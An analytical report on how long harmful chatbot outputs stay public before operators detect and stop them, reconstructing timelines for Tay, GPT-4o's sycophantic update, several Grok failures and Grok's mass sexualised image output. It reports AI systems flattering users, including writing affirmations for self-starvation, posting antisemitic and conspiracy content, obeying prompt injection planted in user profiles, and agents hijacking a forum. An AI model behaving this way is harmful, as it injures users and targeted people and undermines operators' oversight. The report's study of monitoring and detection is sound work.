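# How long harmful chatbot outputs stay public before they are caught, and how many people see them

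## What happens between a chatbot's failure and its correction?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written requests in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, neural networks that learn from huge collections of text how to continue whatever text they receive. The company that runs a chatbot, its operator, shapes the answers with extra training and with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives with every request. Faults can enter at any of these points. A bad update, an obsolete instruction left in the code or a feature without proper safeguards can lead a chatbot to insult people, praise extremists or encourage self-harm. From here on, "failure" means a period in which a chatbot in public use produces harmful outputs at a clearly higher rate than before. A failure lasts until somebody finds and repairs the fault, and the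 number of people who see the harmful outputs depends a good deal on where the chatbot's answers appear.

### How an answer becomes public

Some chatbots publish their own answers. The best known is Grok, which answers questions on X, formerly Twitter. Its developer traded as xAI in 2025 and appears as SpaceXSI in *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026). X's help pages describe a private Grok tab, but users can also write "@grok" in a public post. Grok's account then replies underneath, where strangers can read the answer, and no editor reads it before it goes up. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 of these exchanges from March to May 2025. Four in five requests were replies inside an existing conversation, most often to get information or check a claim, and Grok's median response time was 2.68 minutes. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied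 requests from early 2026 and describe the usual wait as a matter of seconds.

Renault and colleagues counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests made between February and September 2025 to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival AI assistant with its own account on X, according to Wack and Warren. That is more than 6,000 a day for one kind of request in one language. X has since begun to limit Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high. Meta has started testing a similar feature on its network Threads, where users in five countries can bring the account @meta.ai into a public conversation, according to Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?*.

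Most chatbots answer in private, so an output becomes public only when the user shares it, as a screenshot or a link to the conversation. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot became sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing almost anything they proposed. Users posted images of its answers on a large scale, according to Ground News' *OpenAI Reverses GPT-4o Update Following Widespread Sycophancy Complaints*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg account of one case, in which a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about going hungry, and ChatGPT wrote them.

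The two routes leave very different evidence. Outsiders can sample Grok's public replies and count the bad ones. With ChatGPT, they see only the answers users chose to share, presumably the most striking ones, while most bad answers are seen by one person and never become public. So nearly all direct measurements of chatbot exposure concern Grok.

### One cause, many posts

A fault in a chatbot affects every conversation it has, so deleting one bad answer doesn't prevent the next. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 on obsolete instructions that an update had switched back on for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). ChatGPT's sycophancy was similarly widespread because OpenAI gave all 500 million weekly users the same default personality, as the company acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A single repair can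 stop all the bad answers that such a fault causes, whereas a platform dealing with hateful human users has to delete posts or suspend accounts one by one.

A fault of this kind rarely makes every answer harmful. Many requests, such as those about football or film titles, still get harmless replies. The useful measure is therefore the harmful share, the fraction of outputs that are harmful in a given period. If a chatbot posts 1,000 replies in an hour and 20 are harmful, the harmful share for that hour is 2%.

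In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic toxicity classifier over Grok's replies in 182,707 public conversations from March to early October 2025. It flagged 366 of the replies (0.09%), mostly for obscene or merely rude language, often after a user had asked for it. The researchers treat the figure as a lower bound because X may have removed the worst posts before they collected the data.

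The seven months include the antisemitic episode of July 2025, yet the classifier flagged no "identity attacks", its category for abuse aimed at a group. Deletions may explain that, or the classifier may have missed the posts. Even without either problem, the sample would have contained few of them, because in July the researchers collected about 150 conversations for every six hours. At that rate, a 16-hour failure would contribute roughly 400 of the 182,707 conversations. A harmful share averaged over months can therefore look tiny even when the period includes a short, severe failure.

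### The timeline of a failure

From the first fault to the last deletion, a typical failure of a public chatbot runs through six events.

1. A change goes live. The operator releases a new model, new instructions or a new feature.
2. The chatbot produces its first harmful output.
3. Someone outside the company notices, usually a user who receives a bad answer or comes across one.
4. The operator recognises the failure: its staff accept that something in the system is broken and that they are not looking at a few odd replies.
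5. The operator stops the harmful outputs, by undoing the change or by switching the chatbot off.
6. The operator or the platform removes the harmful posts that are still online.

The order can vary. An operator with good monitoring may spot the problem before any user complains, and can start deleting posts while the chatbot is still running. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports that in July 2025, however, xAI thanked X users whose feedback had helped identify the problem with Grok. According to KnowTechie, the company also deleted posts and temporarily disabled the bot.

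This timeline includes three delays. Detection latency is the time from the start of the failure until the operator recognises it. Response latency is the time from that recognition until the chatbot stops producing the harmful outputs. Removal latency is the time from the publication of a harmful post until someone takes it down. A failure has one detection latency and one response latency, but each harmful post has its own removal latency. If the operator deletes nothing until the bot is off, the earliest posts have the longest removal latencies because they stay up throughout the failure and the clean-up.

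Operators of large computer services use measures similar to detection and response latency. In O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, Martin Check, an engineering manager at Microsoft's cloud service Azure, divides an outage into the time to detect it, the time to engage the right engineer and the time to fix it. Azure measures detection time from when customers are first affected, even if its own monitoring has registered nothing. Response latency corresponds to engaging and fixing together. Removal latency has no counterpart, because an outage ends when the service returns, whereas a chatbot's posts remain after the chatbot is fixed. Check also reports that detection took ten times as long when customers found an outage as when monitoring caught it. That ratio is specific to cloud computing and can't be applied to chatbots, but it shows that detection time can depend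 heavily on who notices a failure first.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the ChatGPT episode in enough detail to apply the definitions. According to the company, it began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Detection latency was therefore about three days from the start of the release, or two from its completion. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. Response latency was a few hours if the prompt change counts as the end of the failure, and up to two days if only the full restoration does.

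The example also shows how hard it is to date when a failure was first noticed. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off, days before the company recognised a problem. OpenAI went ahead because its other tests looked good and trial users liked the new version. The start of a failure can be just as hard to date. Operators usually publish when a change went live, and if a busy chatbot has a broken instruction, the first harmful output probably follows within minutes. With a badly guarded feature, the gap could be weeks, because nothing harmful appears until users discover what the feature will do.

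The times for each chatbot failure are better given separately than averaged over many incidents. In the Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulations to show that mean times to recovery or mitigation are poorly suited to making decisions or spotting trends. The record of chatbot failures is also far shorter than Google's record of outages.

### Two clocks

During a failure, the chatbot keeps producing new posts while people keep viewing the ones already published. It takes different actions to stop the new posts and to stop the views.

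Suppose a chatbot publishes 600 replies an hour and a fault raises the harmful share to 5%. It then publishes 30 harmful replies an hour, or 300 in ten hours. This continues until the operator stops the bot, so its duration depends on how long it takes to detect the fault and then respond. Deleting harmful replies does not slow the publication of new ones.

The second clock requires a way of counting views. X counts impressions, which it defines in its developer documentation as the number of times a post appeared on a user's screen. Two viewings by the same user make two impressions. Reach is the number of different people who see a post or a set of posts. If three people see a post and one of them sees it again later, the post has four impressions and a reach of three. Over a whole failure, impressions can far exceed reach, because the same people may follow the same conversations and see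 many of the bot's posts. Exposure is the general word for how much harmful content people see, by either measure.

The public view count on each X post measures impressions, not the number of people who saw it, although X's *About view counts* describes it as a way to see a post's "reach". It includes the author's own views but leaves out views by people who are not logged in, views of the post embedded on other websites, and views of screenshots. These gaps hardly matter for an ordinary post, but much of the audience for a harmful chatbot post that makes the news may see it in these uncounted ways, and the view count will then be too low.

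Posts collect most of their impressions early. This is usually measured by the half-life, the time a post takes to collect half of all the impressions it will ever get. (Some researchers use likes or reposts instead, which can give different results.) In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) tracked the view counts of about 5,000 posts in January 2023 and found a median half-life of 79.5 minutes. They treated the count after 24 hours as the final total, which makes the half-life slightly too short for posts that kept spreading. The posts were a general sample from Twitter, taken two years before Grok began replying there, so applying the figure to a chatbot assumes that its posts collect views at a similar pace.

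Suppose a harmful post would collect 100 impressions in total, with a half-life of 80 minutes. If it went up at noon, it would have 50 impressions by 1.20 p.m. Deleting it then would prevent the other 50, but by the next morning there would be almost none left to prevent.

When the operator switches off the invented bot after ten hours, 40 of its 300 harmful posts are less than 80 minutes old and have not yet reached half their audience. The other 260 have already reached at least half of theirs. All 300 posts keep gathering views after the bot stops until the operator deletes them, and deletion can't undo the views they have already had. Here, detecting the failure an hour sooner helps more than deleting the posts an hour sooner, because it prevents 30 posts from appearing.

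Real posts do not draw such even audiences. Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply received 44 impressions and no likes. Migliarini and colleagues, using a different sample, calculated an average of 38.8 likes per Grok reply. The gap between the median and the average suggests that a small number of replies get most of the attention, though part of it may come from differences in how the teams collected their data. If a failure produces 300 harmful posts, hardly anyone might see them, or one post might reach more people than the rest combined.

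### Exposure and harm

Even a perfect count of impressions would measure only exposure, meaning that a post appeared on a screen. The count is the same whether users scrolled past the post, laughed at it, believed it or felt threatened by it. Some viewers will be journalists and critics who came because the post was already notorious. A post can also do serious harm with a small audience. One that abuses a named person can injure that person with a handful of views, and the affirmations about hunger that ChatGPT wrote would have needed only one reader to do harm if the eating disorder had been real.

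## How long did past failures last, and who noticed them?

Only a few chatbot failures are documented well enough to reconstruct a timeline. Most of the dates come from the operators' later explanations, and the rest come from reporters who were following events at the time. The earliest case came nine years before the Grok failures and involved much simpler technology, but it happened in public in much the same way.

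### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The chatbot imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American and learned from the people who wrote to it. Within hours it was repeating racially charged remarks and then making up its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Many of the worst posts were sentences that users had told Tay to repeat. Tay wrote others itself, and when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up.

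Microsoft suspended Tay's account within 16 hours of launching the chatbot, though the BBC's *Tay* gives a looser figure of 24 hours. Before the suspension, Tay had posted more than 96,000 times, or about 6,000 times an hour. The number of harmful posts is unknown.

The failure lasted less than 16 hours, because it began only when users found the weakness. Microsoft's staff started deleting posts before the shutdown, so they had recognised at least some of the damage by then. It isn't clear when they decided to take the whole bot offline.

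A week later, on 30 March, Microsoft put Tay back online by accident during a test. Tay posted about smoking drugs in front of the police, then got stuck repeating one sentence several times a second in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft quickly took it down again, but the exact times are unknown.

### Grok's replies about "white genocide", May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide", a conspiracy theory that somebody is deliberately wiping out white South Africans. When one user asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary, it discussed attacks on white farmers, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

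xAI later blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, which it dated to about 3.15 a.m. that day, as Gizmodo reported. (The company wrote "PST", but California keeps summer time in May, so the change may have come an hour later by local clocks.)

Reports are much vaguer about when the failure ended. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), published before xAI had explained anything, the replies went on for a few hours on Wednesday. Platformer also reports that they stopped within a few hours, and adds that someone deleted many of them. Neither account gives a clock time. The reporters may have been counting from when people noticed the replies rather than from 3.15 a.m., when most Americans were asleep, so the failure could have lasted three hours or most of the day.

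It is also unclear when xAI recognised the problem. The company ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer, and published its explanation late on Thursday. The replies had stopped long before that, so somebody at xAI had presumably recognised the failure well before the company admitted to it. An operator's first public statement is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it detected a failure.

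A few days later, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. When users questioned it, the chatbot attributed the statement to the same unauthorised change. Chatbots often explain their own behaviour wrongly, so Grok's explanation is weak evidence that the fault continued after the repair, but it makes the end date less certain.

xAI promised several reforms. It would publish its system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and review changes more strictly so that no employee could alter the prompt alone. It would also set up a monitoring team to work around the clock, according to The Decoder. This was the second such incident in three months. In February, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or Elon Musk, xAI's founder, of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed that change on an employee who had come from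 OpenAI. In May it didn't reveal what had happened to the staff responsible, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted.

### Grok's antisemitic replies, July 2025

The next serious failure came less than eight weeks after xAI promised the monitoring team. According to Engadget, xAI said the faulty update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July and stayed active for 16 hours. The update restored old instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to match its users' tone. On Tuesday Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and insulted Poland's prime minister with obscenities in Polish.

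Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. is about 3 p.m. on Tuesday in California. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that Grok's X account froze on Tuesday evening, although people could still use the chatbot in private. Both times may refer to the same moment, since 3 p.m. in California is 6 p.m. in New York, or xAI may have removed the faulty code first and frozen the account some hours later.

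xAI recognised the failure at some point on Tuesday. That day, Grok's account announced that the company was removing inappropriate posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. The hour of recognition is unknown, and so is the time that any particular post stayed up. A public apology followed on Saturday 12 July, as JNS, a Jewish news agency, reported.

The episode reflects poorly on the promised monitoring team. The update went live late in the evening, when a round-the-clock team should be most useful, yet Grok kept posting until the following afternoon, and users helped to identify the problem. Outsiders can't tell whether the team was not yet in place, missed the posts, or reported them and waited for somebody to act. Publishing the system prompt probably didn't help either, because the revived instructions came from a separate piece of code.

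### ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025

The harm from OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o occurred mostly in private chats, and a single flattering answer did not prove that anything was wrong.

OpenAI has said that none of its pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The trial users who had liked the update were in an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the operator compares their reactions with those of other users. That comparison relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The update had also added these ratings to the model's training, which OpenAI believes helped make it more flattering. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, so the trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy.

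OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, but users noticed it. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery and growing concern among users, AI experts and former executives. OpenAI was reviewing user feedback and internal data that weekend, so it is hard to say whether its staff or its users spotted the problem first.

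The failure also ended at different times for free and paying users. On 29 April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users had got the old version back overnight and that paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder (2025).

### Two Grok failures in August 2026

In August 2026, X users found that they could get Grok to repeat provocative statements by putting them in their own profiles. Grok's posts included false accusations against Musk and a call to kill him, according to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on a report by the technology site Futurism. Grok's own explanation was prompt injection, which is text planted where a chatbot will read it and treat it as an instruction. The article gives no times for the first or last of these posts, so the table below omits the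 case.

Reports give usable times for another failure that month, although it affected private chats and produced nonsense instead of abuse. *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026) cites a report by the technology site TechCrunch about a user of Grok's website who asked for a PDF file and received several paragraphs of gibberish. Affected users had noticed the problem by the morning of Wednesday 19 August. On Thursday morning, Grok's account on X told people who complained that the glitch was rare and temporary and that the official status page showed no incidents. That reply was probably automatic, so it doesn't show that xAI's staff knew about the problem. xAI did not answer TechCrunch's request for comment.

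| Failure | Start | First public notice | Operator's recognition | Stop | Removal of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Some hours after launch on 23 March | Hour unknown | Hour unknown, but before the shutdown | Within 16 hours of launch | Began before the shutdown; end unknown |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 24 April, when the release began | Within days; exact time unknown | By Sunday 27 April | Partial fix late on 27 April; old version back on about 29 April | Does not apply to private chats |
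| Grok, May 2025 | About 3.15 a.m. on 14 May | 14 May; hour unknown | Unknown | 14 May, after "a few hours" | Someone deleted many replies; times unknown |
| Grok, July 2025 | About 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July | 8 July; hour unknown | 8 July; hour unknown | About 3 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July, by xAI's count | Under way on 8 July; end unknown |
| Grok gibberish, August 2026 | Unknown | By the morning of 19 August | No public sign by 20 August | Unknown | Does not apply to private chats |

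### Who raised the alarm?

Users noticed the bad answers in all five cases, and no operator has publicly said that an automated monitor detected them first. OpenAI comes closest, since it was watching its own data as well as the complaints. Users probably notice first less often than these cases suggest, because when a monitor catches a fault within minutes, few people see the posts and the press doesn't report it.

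Company staff sometimes have doubts before outsiders do, as OpenAI's testers did about GPT-4o. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety in developing Grok. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety issues to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). A lawsuit over Grok's sexualised images similarly claims that staff warnings were ignored, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

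The claims in the lawsuits are only allegations, and Kim's were about safety in general. If they are true, part of the delay before an operator recognises a failure can be the time its managers take to believe their own staff, which better monitoring software wouldn't shorten.

### Were obvious faults caught sooner?

The obvious faults in public replies ended sooner than the flattery from OpenAI's chatbot. Tay and the two Grok failures of 2025 each stopped within about a day, whereas OpenAI took three days just to recognise the flattery. Anyone who asks about a baseball player's salary and gets a lecture on genocide knows at once that something is wrong. But a single flattering answer can look normal, and it takes many answers to see that the chatbot has become more flattering.

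But with so few cases, we can't separate the effect of a fault being obvious from the effect of it being public. Strangers could see and share Grok's bad replies, while most of ChatGPT's were seen only by the user who received them. OpenAI's release also came just before a weekend, which may have delayed the fix.

The gibberish that xAI's chatbot produced in August 2026 suggests that how quickly a failure is caught depends a good deal on who sees it. The fault was obvious, yet a day after users noticed it, xAI had given no public sign of noticing it too. The bad answers appeared in private chats and probably reached only a small group of users, and TechCrunch couldn't reproduce them. A status page usually tracks whether a service is running, so it can show no problem even when a chatbot is promptly answering in nonsense.

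Some public faults also look like a joke at first. On 20 November 2025, users reported that Grok had begun praising Musk absurdly, for instance by ranking him above the basketball player LeBron James for "holistic fitness". Musk blamed manipulative prompts the next day, and many of the replies later disappeared. It is unclear when the praise began. xAI had released a new version of Grok on 17 November after quietly testing it on users for two weeks. If that version was the cause, some users could have been receiving such answers for almost three weeks before the reports.

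### How much of the delay went to recognising, and how much to acting?

The GPT-4o case is the only one where we can separate the time taken to recognize the problem from the time taken to fix it. Recognizing the problem took roughly three of the five days before the old version was fully restored. If the Sunday-night prompt change counts as the end instead, it took nearly all of the time.

Grok's failure in July 2025 lasted 16 hours, but how long xAI took to recognise it is unknown. If xAI recognised it at noon on Tuesday, for example, the detection latency was 13 hours and the response latency was three. If xAI recognised it at 8 a.m., they were nine and seven. The split doesn't affect exposure, because the bot posts at the same rate whether or not the operator has recognised the failure. But an operator needs to know the split to decide which delay to shorten.

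How quickly an operator can act also depends on what it can switch off. xAI could freeze one account on X and leave its private chatbot running. OpenAI was unlikely to shut down ChatGPT for everyone because it had become too flattering, and it restored the old version slowly to keep the service stable. A bot that posts from a single account should be much quicker to stop, if someone on duty has the authority to pause it.

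### Operators date their own failures

Most of the precise times in the table come from the operators, and only they have the logs to check them. The measured length of a failure can also depend heavily on the chosen starting point, as in July 2025. On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Around the same time, the company added a line to Grok's published system prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI removed that line after the antisemitic posts and restored it on 15 July.

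In its apology, xAI blamed only the separate update of 7 July. That may be correct, and xAI's willingness to restore the published line suggests that it believed this explanation. But if that line contributed to the posts, the failure may have begun days earlier, and the detection latency would then be days instead of less than 16 hours. An operator has an interest in attributing a failure to one bad update that it fixed quickly. Outsiders could check xAI's account by looking for the earliest harmful replies, but they would need copies made before the clean-up deleted them.

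### Failures that nobody recorded

A larger problem is that a failure enters the record only if somebody notices it and makes it public. Catalogues of AI incidents can't correct for this, because they depend on published reports. The AI Incident Database accepts submitted reports, and its material on Tay includes Microsoft's own apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). The monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) classifies news articles. Its entry on Kim's lawsuit, *xAI Faces Lawsuit Over Unsafe AI Practices and Harmful Content Generation* (2026), dates from June 2026, at least nine months after the warnings that Kim describes. The dates of such entries can't be used to measure detection latency, because they reflect when the news broke.

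The missing cases also distort the average delay before a failure is noticed. Suppose ten chatbots fail on the same day. People notice four of the failures after one day and three after 30 days, but never notice the other three. A catalogue compiled after a week contains four failures, with an average delay of one day. A year later it contains seven, with an average of about 13 days. It still omits the three that nobody noticed, which may be the worst. The real record has the same bias. It can include recent failures only if somebody caught them quickly, and the subtle ones are the most likely to be missing.

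A serious incident can stay out of the record until a reporter finds it. In September 2026, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had hijacked a German wiki forum. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, according to *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026). If Reuters had missed it, a catalogue built from news reports might not include it.

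## How many sexualised images did Grok post before X restricted it?

The best-measured failure of a public chatbot began in the last days of 2025, when X users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them in underwear, swimwear or sexual poses. Grok's account posted the results publicly. In 11 days it posted about three million sexualised images, including almost two million of women and about 23,000 of children. These figures are estimates, but two teams that classified the images separately reached similar totals for images of women. The feature did what users asked, and simple requests were enough, whereas Grok's antisemitic replies in July had resulted from a faulty instruction.

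### How a new button led to millions of images

Months earlier, in May 2025, 404 Media had reported that Grok would remove women's clothes in public replies on X. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites that article. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that requests for such images grew throughout December.

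On 24 December, Musk announced that X users could now edit images with Grok (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*). An "Edit Image" button appeared on other people's pictures by default. X didn't notify the person whose picture a user was editing and offered no way to opt out (PetaPixel, 2025, *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission*). Users were already warning of misuse on 24 December. Several later accounts, including a news report carried by Newswav, date the feature to 29 December instead. X may have introduced it in stages, but the sources don't confirm this.

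The number of images Grok posted surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before the surge and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

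On 8 January (9 January in some reports), X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

### Why one count is 1.8 million and the other three million

Conger and colleagues took the total number of images, 4.4 million, from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images containing women, the other classified images as sexual or not, and the team checked a selection by hand. At least 41% were sexualised images of women, which comes to 1.8 million of the 4.4 million.

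The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. Its researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to classify each image by whether it looked like a photograph, whether it was sexualised and how old the people in it appeared to be, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). They checked the images of children by hand. CCDH's table, which appears in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, lists 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, or 65%. Of these, 101 probably showed children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, these counts give an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of children.

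The New York Times estimated 1.8 million images and CCDH three million, mostly because the Times counted only women while CCDH also counted men and children. CCDH's total includes almost two million images of women, according to the report on Newswav, which is close to the Times's figure. The other million or so presumably show mostly men. The agreement is weaker evidence about the overall volume, because both teams relied on outside counts of Grok's posts and could have shared an error.

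The teams also defined sexualised images differently. CCDH included any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as sexual poses, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. A picture of someone standing on a beach in a swimsuit would therefore count. The New York Times counted an image only if its second model classified it as sexual, and called its own figure conservative.

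Both totals count sexualised images regardless of consent. CCDH didn't look at users' requests, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures Grok generated from a text description. Some of the people depicted had asked for the images themselves. Copyleaks' *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025), a blog post by a company that sells AI-detection tools, traces the trend to adult performers who used Grok for marketing. Almost immediately, users began making the same requests about women who had not consented.

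Indirect evidence suggests that consent was unusual. For the AI Forensics report *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Almost all were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the user had not written the original post. However, that figure covers every kind of request, including ordinary questions.

Bouchaud also collected 20,000 of Grok's images from the same eight days and used a Google model to describe them, finding people in minimal attire in 53%. The researcher Genevieve Oh examined 24 hours of images from 5 to 6 January and found about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). TechSpot (2026) reported Oh's calculations that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised and that the other leading websites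 for such material produced 79 an hour between them.

| Measurement | Dates | Images examined | What counted | Share of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised photorealistic images of anyone | 65% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
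| Oh | 5–6 January | One day's posts | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |

Oh's figure of 6,700 sexualised images an hour doesn't fit well with the other estimates. CCDH's total works out at about 11,400 an hour. A stricter definition can't easily explain the difference, since Oh classed a larger share of the images as sexualised. Either Oh's collection missed many posts or Grok's output had dropped by 5 January.

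### How far off could the totals be?

CCDH's random sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, but a random sample can include too many or too few by chance. When such images are rare in the sample, the typical chance error is about the square root of the number found, which here is about 10. The usual 95% range extends roughly twice that far in each direction, from 81 to 121 images. Each image in the sample stands for about 231 that Grok posted, so the sample is compatible with a total of about 19,000 to 28,000 sexualised images of children.

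With a sample of 20,000 images, the sampling error in the 65% figure is less than one percentage point either way, or about 30,000 images in a total of three million. Mistakes by the classifier could change the total by ten times as much. CCDH's model had an F1 score of 95%, according to Red Hot Cyber. This score combines the share of flagged images that really were sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the model flagged. If false alarms and misses were equally common, they would cancel out and the total would be right. The true total would be about 2.7 million if every mistake was a false alarm, and about 3.3 million if every mistake was a miss.

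The hand check removed adults whom the model had misclassified as children, but it couldn't recover children whom the model had misclassified as adults. CCDH also left about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children out of the count.

Bouchaud's sample was the same size as CCDH's but gives a much lower rate. A manual search of its images of apparent minors found 30 in minimal attire, compared with CCDH's 101, and chance alone can't explain the gap. Most of Bouchaud's dates fall before the surge, and the category was narrower because it covered clothing but not poses. At Bouchaud's rate, the full 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 of apparent minors in minimal attire, compared with CCDH's estimate of 23,000. The range of 19,000 to 28,000 therefore applies only to CCDH's definition and dates, and accounts only for chance variation in the sample.

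People tend to leave out these limits when they repeat the number. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH's figure is a central estimate, so the true number could be lower, and CCDH classified the images by its own definition, not a legal one.

### What each day of delay added

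CCDH's three million images over 11 days average about 273,000 a day. If X had acted one day sooner, it would have prevented the last day's images, which may have numbered far more or far fewer than that average.

If a bot posted 10,000 harmful images on its first day and doubled its output every day, it would post 310,000 in five days, an average of 62,000 a day. It would post 160,000 of those on the fifth day, so stopping it after four days would prevent more than half the total.

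Grok's output also rose steeply, though less regularly. The New York Times totals imply that it posted about 35,000 images of all kinds a day before 31 December and 489,000 a day afterwards. CCDH's daily average is pulled down because its 11 days include 29 and 30 December, when Grok was still posting far less. If 65% of the later images were sexualised, Grok posted an average of about 318,000 sexualised images a day from 31 December to 8 January. If Oh's lower count reflects a real drop, the daily number was below that average in the last few days.

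The harmful share probably rose too, but much less than the number of images. It was already 53% in Bouchaud's sample and reached 85% in Oh's, though their definitions differed. If about half of the images Grok posted in the nine days before the surge were sexualised, it had posted some 150,000 sexualised images by the time Musk shared the bikini picture.

### Outsiders noticed within days

On 31 December, staff at Copyleaks browsed the public page that collects Grok's images and saw roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute. This rate was enough to show that something was wrong, but it greatly underestimated Grok's total output of such images because they counted only clear cases among the images they saw. The international press was reporting the story by 2 January. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) describes a musician in Rio de Janeiro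 who posted a photograph of herself just before midnight on New Year's Eve. The next day she found notifications from users asking Grok to undress her.

It is harder to say when the company recognised the failure. On 1 January, Grok's account expressed regret for an image of two young girls that it had posted on 28 December (Zeale, 2026). The account also posted that it had found "lapses in safeguards" and was urgently fixing them, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). But Grok writes posts automatically, so neither message proves that any employee knew. Musk responded to the controversy on 2 January with a laughing emoji, according to Harrison Dupré. X's safety team made its first official statement on 3 January, blaming the users who had made the requests and announcing no change to Grok (Ars Technica, *X blames users for Grok-generated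 CSAM; no fixes announced*, 2026).

The company had therefore recognised the problem by 3 January. Detection latency, counted from 29 December, was at most five days. Response latency was at least five days if the failure ended with the limit to paying users, and at least 11 if it ended with the restriction of 14 January. Detection latency was probably shorter and response latency longer, since complaints had been building for days before the statement and Musk had joined the craze on 31 December.

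The second date is the better end point because the first restriction still let paying users make the images. AI Forensics found that verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the first restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users kept making images at the same rate, the restriction cut output by 78%. It did little to limit what they could request. On 9 January, analysts at the research group CIR took 15 minutes to find two ways users could still make sexual images of children, according to CIR's *Grok'd*. AI Forensics found that by 13 to 14 January, fewer than 10% of Grok's images showed people in minimal attire, down from about half.

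If X had introduced even the weaker restriction at the start of 4 January, the day after its first statement, Grok would have posted about 1.2 million fewer sexualised images by the end of 8 January. This estimate assumes that Grok would otherwise have posted 318,000 a day and that the restriction would have prevented 78% of them.

### Why did X take so long to act?

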